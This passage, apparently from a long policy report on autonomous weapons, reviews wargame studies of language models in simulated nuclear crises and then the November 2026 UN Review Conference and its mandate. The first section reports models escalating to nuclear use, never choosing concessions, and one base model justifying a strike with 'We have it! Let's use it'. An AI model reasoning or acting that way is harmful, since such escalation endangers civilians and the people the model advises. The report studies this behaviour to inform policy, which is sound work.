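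Every model's average score rose from start to end in every situation, though most of the increases were not statistically significant. GPT-3.5's score rose from 10 to 26 in the neutral situation. In some games, scores also jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that would let them predict these jumps. This unpredictability is closer to the Holy See's concern than the rise in average scores is.

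GPT-4-Base had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, as chatbots are. In one run, its output gave "We have it! Let's use it" as the reason for a nuclear attack. The other models' much lower rates suggest that such training helps.

All of these models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested three newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself.

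Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Payne gave the models 30 options described in words and scored each option on a hidden scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, with 450 marking the first use of tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons.

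At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to milder steps, such as nuclear alerts and demonstrations, which both sides took in 95 per cent of games.

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Nuclear moves made the opponent de-escalate only a quarter of the time. The results are alarming, but the games had winners and losers, and a real leader who gives up a disputed province to avoid nuclear war has not lost in the same sense.

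All-out nuclear war happened three times, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two wars came from a rule that occasionally replaced a move with a more severe one, and only the side that had made the move knew about the change. GPT-5.2 had picked options worth 725 and 950, and the rule raised both to 1,000. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the study on this point. The criticism is fair as far as the models' intentions go, but the Holy See's warning describes just this kind of accident, which the other side mistakes for an attack, so the rule makes the study more relevant to that warning. A bigger weakness is that accidents in the study could only make a move more severe, whereas real faults can also stop a missile from launching.

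Payne's comparison of different pairs in the same alliance crisis is the most useful result for the Holy See's claim:

| Pair | Highest level reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 850 (strategic nuclear threat) | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude | 575 (above first nuclear use) | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 (nuclear signalling) | 40 turns |

As with the two navies, the outcome depended on the combination of systems. GPT-5.2 would have seemed safe to anyone who had only seen it play against itself. But these are single games, and another run might have gone differently.

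GPT-5.2 also escalated further in games with a deadline, where its median peak was 900, compared with 175 in games without one. It lost every open-ended game but won three-quarters of those with a time limit. The deadlines came with different crisis stories, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the stories. If time pressure does increase escalation, that is a bad sign for military use, where time is nearly always short.

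### Newer models and the cause of escalation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time.

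This is far below Payne's figures, but Jensen and colleagues counted single answers with no opponent to reply, while Payne counted whole games, in which each side had many chances to cross a threshold. A model that rarely chooses nuclear use in a single answer could still choose it at some point in many forty-turn games.

The answers were also unstable. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser that changes its answer when asked again is hard for its own side to rely on and even harder for an opponent to predict. The answers also varied by country. The average rate of nuclear options was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States, though some of that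 difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the cause is the text the models were trained on. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons.

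In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the rules of the games cause the escalation. They let models set their own goals in a border crisis and describe their moves freely. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran only a few games. They propose running a few hundred with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately.

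Even if League and Dawson are right, the result is only partly reassuring. Armies give their systems objectives, so a model that avoids escalation only when it has no objective would soon escalate in military use.

### Comparisons with human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human players, which Payne and Jensen's team did not do. The 214 human players had military, government, intelligence or academic backgrounds and worked in 48 teams, advising the US president in a simulated crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, each simulating the discussion within a team.

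The scenario includes an accident with an autonomous weapon. In the first move, players recommend rules for a new AI-enabled weapon on American ships. In the second, the president has used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it has misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia. Players then decide how to respond to China.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Although GPT-3.5 matched the humans most closely, it was also the most confrontational of the three models. All three were more likely than the humans to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the humans to use the new weapon, but only to help with targeting.

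The models were also poor substitutes for people because their simulated advisers hardly argued, and describing the advisers as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A real team might include someone who objects to a reckless plan and persuades the others.

Rivera and colleagues note that people in similar games tend to be more cautious than the models they tested, but people can escalate too. In 1983 American officials and officers played a war game called Proud Prophet that ended in a nuclear exchange. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken, its opening stages caused half a billion simulated deaths. Human players also know that nobody will really die, so they may take risks they would refuse in a real crisis. The evidence does not establish that current models are generally more aggressive than people.

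### Evidence about the weapons themselves

These experiments are much better evidence about AI advisers to governments than about autonomous weapons. None of the models steered a weapon. They had time to write paragraphs of reasoning and received accurate descriptions of events, while a ship's defences have seconds to respond and must rely on noisy radar data. A loitering munition that follows fixed rules also has no training texts about nuclear strategy to imitate. Even for advisers, Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no government should base policy on such games without an auditable safety case, partly because a language model acting as referee can introduce escalation itself.

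Two studies from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, deal more directly with autonomous weapons. For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong, Yurchak and colleagues held a wargame in which people commanded forces that included autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The researchers recommended more such games, as well as checks on how far each new system might encourage escalation. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Their game began with the two sides already at war, so it could not show whether the machines would start a war.

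Real incidents provide a little more evidence. Radar interference probably caused the second Patriot shootdown of 2003. This was an unforeseen interaction between machines with a fatal result, but no enemy system fired back.

A proper test would connect the control software of two real defence systems in a simulator. Engineers could introduce small faults, such as a lost drone or a false radar track, and count how often these faults led to shots at a crewed ship. They could then repeat the runs with an officer who had to approve each such shot, and measure how many accidental battles this prevented and how many real attacks got through.

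The test would need many runs. If none of 10,000 simulated encounters escalated, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. For two navies whose ships met 100 times a day, that would mean up to 11 accidental battles a year. The engineers would also have to guess at the enemy's software, which is secret and may change with the next update. The test could therefore prove that a particular pair of systems is dangerous, but not that a navy's own system is safe against every opponent.

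## The Review Conference of November 2026 and what it decided

Governments arrived at the Review Conference with an agreed text. The expert group had adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September, and the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced it the next day. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story, calls it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The group's chair, In den Bosch, told the preparatory meeting that it was "a monumental result". Austria's delegate told the same meeting that the text's ambition was "quite below our expectations".

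Both views have some merit. Governments had argued for a decade about what an autonomous weapon is, and 128 of them had accepted one description. But they reached agreement partly by removing material in the last few days.

### What the expert group agreed

In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The final version defines these weapons by what they can do. The group rejected proposals to define them by purpose or primary function instead, according to the United Nations transcript of its last day. A navy therefore cannot exclude a missile-defence gun from the definition by calling it defensive.

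The American delegate praised this description as having "long eluded us". But it is only a "working characterization", and Türkiye pointed out that it leaves future understandings open, so any government can dispute it again when states negotiate treaty language.

A definition this broad includes many weapons that almost nobody wants to ban, so the rules that follow it matter a great deal. France's delegate said the report keeps the two-tier structure. The prohibitions appear to add little to existing law. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, In den Bosch had brought one of the main paragraphs into line with the Convention's preamble. The preamble restates the old rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which every party accepted when it joined.

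For the remaining weapons, the group agreed on legal reviews, measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and accountability. Armenia's delegate also welcomed the responsible chain of command and the safeguards against unreliable or biased systems in the draft of 3 September.

### Control, judgement and the missing paragraphs

American and Turkish delegates both described the agreed concepts as "control and human judgment". The December draft said "context-appropriate human judgement and control", in which "human" applies to both nouns, but in the newer order it may apply only to judgement. Italy's delegate said that people can exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". Under that wording, an officer who sets a search area in the morning and leaves a munition to pick its targets in the afternoon could claim to have exercised control.

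The rule on understanding changed in a similar way. In den Bosch said it is difficult to ensure that somebody understands a system, so the text now requires that its use and expected effects "can be understood". An army could arguably meet that requirement by having a good manual, even if nobody on duty had read it. That would fall short of the "self-aware" control the Holy See asks for.

The day before the group finished, In den Bosch also removed a whole paragraph. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it "implies treaty language", while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Austria's delegate regretted the loss and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things. It may have been the part of the text closest to the Holy See's demand for a pause in development.

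More changes followed on the last day. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. France later listed missing subjects, including reviews of modified weapons, technical standards for tests, and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Türkiye had still referred to a paragraph on mission parameters a few hours before the report was adopted, so the group apparently weakened or dropped that limit during the evening.

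Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded reservations. It said that "must" in the text refers only to obligations a state already has, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. France and Portugal, which were much more favourable to the text, also noted that it was not a treaty.

The group recommended that the parties at the Review Conference endorse the elements "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument. It also recommended that they settle the hardest question, how the group would continue, by consensus at the conference.

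### The joint appeal and the supporters of a treaty

António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the heads of the UN and the Red Cross, first appealed together in October 2023 for a treaty by 2026. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, writing in a text Silverman quotes that their concerns were the same but "the risks have intensified". They called the Review Conference "the clearest path available" to a decision to negotiate a binding instrument. They also warned against weapons that "make it easier to wage war", an argument Leo XIV had made in the encyclical three months earlier.

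Support for negotiations was broad. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported in August that over 70 states, including 66 parties to the Convention, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Reuters, in The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), reported that around 100 countries backed introducing binding rules within a short time. A government can favour binding rules without being ready to negotiate from a particular draft, which may explain some of the difference between the two counts.

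Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed that negotiations begin. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian, they wanted a binding treaty within one year. Austria had argued at the preparatory meeting that another mandate for discussion would not settle what the experts had left unsettled. Panama suggested that if governments did choose another such mandate, the group should meet for at most five days.

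### Why Russia, the United States and Israel objected

Russia considers existing humanitarian law sufficient. Its delegate also told the preparatory meeting that the expert group should "remain a forum for discussions" and called work in any other forum counterproductive. Together, these positions would keep autonomous weapons in the only forum where Russia can veto the result.

The United States asked for more time, and its delegate said in September that the experts still had to work out how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The delegate proposed a multi-year mandate, legal and technical subgroups, and voluntary exchanges between governments about their own practice. Some of this is reasonable, since France also thought that modified weapons needed more expert work. But technical questions do not explain the American opposition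 to binding rules, because negotiators can discuss software updates while drafting a treaty. The opposition comes more from the American argument that autonomy can spare civilians.

Israel also opposed binding rules. Press reports from the week contain no separate reason for its position, but in earlier discussions Israel has said that existing humanitarian law is enough.

*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats also named Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye among the governments resisting binding rules. India had said in September that it wanted more time to deliberate and did not want new technology stigmatized. Because a single objection can block a decision under the consensus rule, most of these governments could let Russia object and take little of the blame themselves.

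### From the agenda dispute to the last night

On Monday 16 November, Russia objected to the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and some formal meetings were cancelled because of disputes over the rules of procedure. Delegations continued informally to get around the veto. Russia had used similar tactics two years earlier, when it would confirm the rules for the annual meeting only if the parties restricted observers. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the whole of that meeting was held informally.

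The United States proposed on the first day that talks continue for five more years and aim at optional guidelines. Others looked for something in between:

| Who | Legal force they wanted | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The seven proposing states | Binding treaty | One year |
| Red Cross | Binding rules | One year |
| France | "Hybrid document", partly binding | – |
| Germany | An "international instrument", not specifically a protocol | – |
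| United States | Optional guidelines | Five years |
| Final decision | Undecided | Report in 2028 |

By Friday evening the talks had passed their deadline. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that some nations, including Russia, were stalling and that negotiators were considering a non-binding deal. Diplomats spent much of the night on a few words. Løvold reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they feared leaving with nothing. The conference, under its Swiss president, Julien Thöni, ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday.

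### What "elaborate, by consensus" means

The parties decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons under humanitarian law. The expert group is to report back in 2028. The parties did not specify in the decision whether the instrument will be legally binding.

The verb is less of a novelty than the dispute over it suggests. The parties had already used it in 2021, according to United Nations (2022), and changed it in the next mandate, which United Nations' *Final report* (2025) recalls:

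| Mandate | The group's task |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The last words of each row show the progress. The experts were first to work on measures, then on parts of an instrument, and now they are to produce the instrument itself.

Elsewhere in the UN, "elaborate" can mean drafting a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to elaborate a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted one five years later. Because the Assembly had used the word "convention", everyone knew what kind of document the committee was writing. But the experts in Geneva don't know what kind they are writing, and could draft a sixth protocol, a political declaration, or a mixture such as France wants.

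A mandate to negotiate would not have guaranteed an agreement. In 2007 the Convention's parties told an expert group to negotiate a proposal on cluster munitions, and four years later they gave up without an agreement. A mandate to negotiate a binding protocol would still have been useful, because it would have settled the legal form and left governments to argue only about the content. Now they can argue about both until 2028.

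For now, the mandate only requires governments to let the expert group work on a text. No government has to accept a particular rule or change its weapons. The experts need consensus to finish the text, and the parties will need it again at a later meeting to adopt the text and settle its legal status. Løvold points out that a "binding protocol" remains open to delaying tactics at that meeting. The 2028 date is only a deadline for reporting, so governments could meet it and still have no rules.

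A protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it, as with the Convention's other protocols, so Russia could allow one to be adopted and stay out. Its resistance suggests that it expects a protocol to affect even states that don't join, for instance by making their weapons harder to sell or defend in public.

### Progress or collapse

The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward" and wrote that the parties had agreed to "begin drafting an instrument". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces the ministry's statement next to a much gloomier Swiss news report. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian wrote that the talks had collapsed.

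A Swiss ambassador presided over the conference, so the ministry had a reason to present it as a success. Some campaigners want governments to take the subject elsewhere, which gave them a reason to call it a failure. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, quotes Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International, who called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty, because Guterres had wanted a binding deal in 2026.

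The diplomats who spoke anonymously probably described the result most accurately. One, from a country that supports new law, told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". In Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), another complained of obstacles from the military powers but said of a protocol that "at least it remains a possibility". "Collapse" fits the attempt to get a treaty mandate but not the talks as a whole, which have a more specific task than before and a shorter timetable than the United States wanted.

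### The Holy See's demands beside the results

| The Holy See's demand | Expert group's report, September | Mandate, November |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate moratorium on development and use | No | No |
| Binding instrument | Nature left open | Nature left open |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Missing from the July draft, with no sign that it returned | Experts could add it if nobody objects |
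| Ban where accidental human casualties are expected | Only the existing rules against indiscriminate harm | Same |
| Regulation of other autonomous weapons | Legal reviews, risk reduction, accountability | Experts to develop |
| Effective, "self-aware" human control | "Control and human judgment" | Experts to develop |
| International AI organisation | No | No |

The Holy See made the most progress on regulation, the request it had set out in the least detail. It made no progress on the moratorium or the AI organisation. In September, Türkiye had even stated for the record that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data, which inspectors from such an organisation would probably need.

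No government appears to have taken up the moratorium at the conference. The seven states most in favour of a treaty asked for negotiations instead, and the Red Cross asked for binding rules within a year. They had a practical reason to leave out a moratorium, since it would have needed the same consensus as a treaty mandate, and Russia and the United States would have had to give up weapons immediately, before any rules existed.

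Governments can adopt a moratorium without a conference. In 1992 the United States unilaterally stopped exporting anti-personnel mines, and other countries followed before any treaty banned them. A government that supports the Holy See could declare a national pause at any time. Countries without autonomous weapons would give up nothing by doing so and change little, so the first useful pause would have to come from a country that makes them.

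The Holy See does not appear to have published any speech its delegation gave at the Review Conference, and the informal sessions left little public record. The closest available statement is its February address to the Conference on Disarmament. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports that the Vatican diplomat Daniel Pacho repeated the call for a moratorium there and said that new technologies are "changing the ways wars are fought". That claim is more modest and easier to defend than the November paper's claim about the nature of warfare.

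The Holy See could have blocked the final decision, but it let through a mandate that met none of its main demands. That was sensible, since a veto would have ended the only talks that include the countries it wants to persuade.

### Blinding lasers, a ban inside the Convention

The Convention has banned only one weapon before armies used it, and that ban began with a small group of states. Sweden and Switzerland raised the danger of blinding lasers in 1986, and the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and weapons experts to study it. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser weapon for sale, and the American military had several laser programmes. That September the Pentagon announced that it would not use lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the Convention's parties adopted Protocol IV the following month.

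Consensus became possible only after the largest military power had decided that it could do without the weapon. Armies also gave up fairly little, because they kept the lasers they valued most, those used for measuring distances and guiding bombs.

The drafters made this possible by writing a narrow rule. Protocol IV covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and explicitly excludes blinding as a side effect of other military lasers. In the current debate, by contrast, the expert group rejected a test based on design, and the Holy See wants to ban some autonomous weapons because of the accidents they can be expected to cause. A broad definition closes loopholes, but it also requires armies to give up more.

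A ban modelled on Protocol IV would cover only weapons designed to select people as targets. It would not affect missile-defence guns or radar-hunting munitions, so it would have the best chance of passing by consensus. But it would be easy to evade, because an army could say that its drone was designed to hunt trucks and then send it against trucks full of people. Neither Russia nor the United States has yet declared that it can do without the weapons the ban would cover.

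According to Bot Mutiny, The Guardian said that the Convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That claim is right if it excludes Protocol V, the 2003 agreement on explosive remnants of war.

### Cluster munitions, a ban outside it

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs over a wide area. Many fail to explode, and they go on killing farmers and children for years. In November 2006, a few months after Israel had used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon, the Convention's Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate about them. Norway immediately invited willing governments to Oslo, where 46 of them promised in February 2007 to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008.

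Norway, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See formed the core group that led the process. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand were also among the seven states that proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2026. Negotiators adopted the treaty in Dublin in May 2008, and the Holy See signed and ratified it on 3 December, the day it opened for signature. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the weapons. The Holy See still promotes it. In *Statement of H.E. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero*, Balestrero (2025) told the treaty's members that it legally obliges them to bring in more countries, and lamented that armies continue to use the weapons.

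The treaty's definition exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and attack a single target, and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself. So the governments that wrote this ban, with the Holy See among their leaders, accepted target-seeking technology as a way of protecting civilians. That gives some support to the American argument, although the exemption does not cover the CBU-105, which has forty submunitions.

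The record since 2008 is mixed. Members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, well over a million munitions. But the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their current war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the treaty, because it fears a Russian attack.

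The treaty influenced at least one company in a country that had not joined it. Textron, the American maker of the CBU-105, announced in 2016 that it would stop production, citing falling orders and the political climate. American diplomats in Geneva were still praising the bomb in 2018.

The Convention's own talks on cluster munitions continued in parallel until 2011. The United States, Russia and China were willing to accept a protocol banning cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty governments, most of them members of the new treaty, rejected it because it would have given legal cover to newer ones. Their reasoning was defensible, since a weak rule can make a weapon seem acceptable. As a result, however, the largest arsenals remained under no specific limit.

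### Starting by majority vote

Governments have two ways to begin formal negotiations without Russia's consent and still keep some connection to the UN.

One route is Article 8 of the Convention, which lets any party propose a new protocol. If a majority agrees, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference on it. Panama suggested in September that the parties look at Article 8, and mentioned a working paper in which Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore raise the option. With 128 parties, a majority is 65. Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties ready to negotiate, just enough if all of them were also willing to override Russia.

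This would keep Russia from blocking the start of negotiations, but Russia could probably still block the adoption of a protocol. Article 8 requires such a conference to adopt protocols in the same manner as the Convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980.

The other way is through the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the Assembly's third resolution on the subject in three years, affirms that humanitarian and human rights law apply to these weapons. The second passed in 2024 by 166 votes to 3. Voting for a resolution is much easier than accepting a treaty, so fewer governments would join a treaty than voted for that resolution.

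Two precedents had very different results. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, and several large arms exporters joined. In 2016 the Assembly voted to start negotiations on banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state took part in them or has joined the resulting treaty. The Holy See cannot vote in the Assembly, but it was a full participant in those negotiations and one of the first to ratify the treaty.

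Autonomous weapons now look more like the second case. In 2013 the main exporters had helped write the treaty, and only a few isolated governments opposed it. In 2026 the objectors include the United States and Russia, and several American allies share their doubts.

### Leaving without the main military powers

The Express Tribune reports that some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for a process outside the Convention. They argue that in Geneva, the states that want rules have repeatedly given up wording to keep the others in the talks. Outside the Convention, these states could vote, and so could include the ban on targeting people that the expert group left out. They could also write the treaty before these weapons become as ordinary as artillery.

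Some governments that want a treaty still oppose moving the subject to another forum. South Africa asked in September for a clear negotiating mandate but warned that rival processes would deepen divisions. Japan and South Korea stressed the value of having all the major powers in one place. The major powers' participation matters because a ban among states that have no autonomous weapons would not have protected anyone in Zaporizhzhia or Kyiv.

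The disagreement depends on whether a strict treaty would lead countries outside it to give up weapons too. Suppose, for illustration, that the countries willing to join own 10 per cent of the world's autonomous weapons and the countries that would stay out own 90 per cent. A strict treaty that removed all its members' weapons would cut the total by 10 per cent. If every country instead accepted a mild protocol that removed one weapon in five, the total would fall by 20 per cent. The strict treaty would match that only if the outsiders followed its example and gave up about 11 per cent of their weapons.

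Textron's decision suggests that such pressure on outsiders can work, but the American deliveries to Ukraine suggest that it weakens when a war makes the weapon useful. Cluster munitions were also easier to give up because armies had other ways to attack the same targets, whereas the armies fighting in Ukraine see autonomy as a solution to jamming. The mild protocol in the example may never exist. If Russia keeps blocking everything, the comparison is between a strict treaty that cuts 10 per cent and talks that cut nothing.

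Political support is also weaker than in 2007. Belgium is the only NATO member among the seven proposing states. NATO countries would have to ask whether their soldiers could still fight alongside Americans who use the banned weapons. The cluster munitions treaty has an article on such joint operations. A treaty on autonomous weapons would need one too, probably more complicated, because allied forces increasingly share software and data.

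The case for negotiating outside the Convention is stronger for some rules than for others. A ban on weapons that target people is simple enough for the public to understand, and it could stigmatize these weapons even in countries that do not sign. Rules on testing, software changes and legal reviews are of little use unless the armies that own the systems cooperate. Governments could therefore negotiate the ban separately and leave the technical rules to the Convention's expert group. Russia and the United States might then treat the ban as a reason to stop cooperating on the technical rules.

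Most governments will probably wait for the 2028 report, since they have just agreed to it. Those that may want to leave can use the two years to draft a text and find out how many others would follow. Norway was able to move within months in 2007 because it already had partners and a clear idea of the treaty it wanted.
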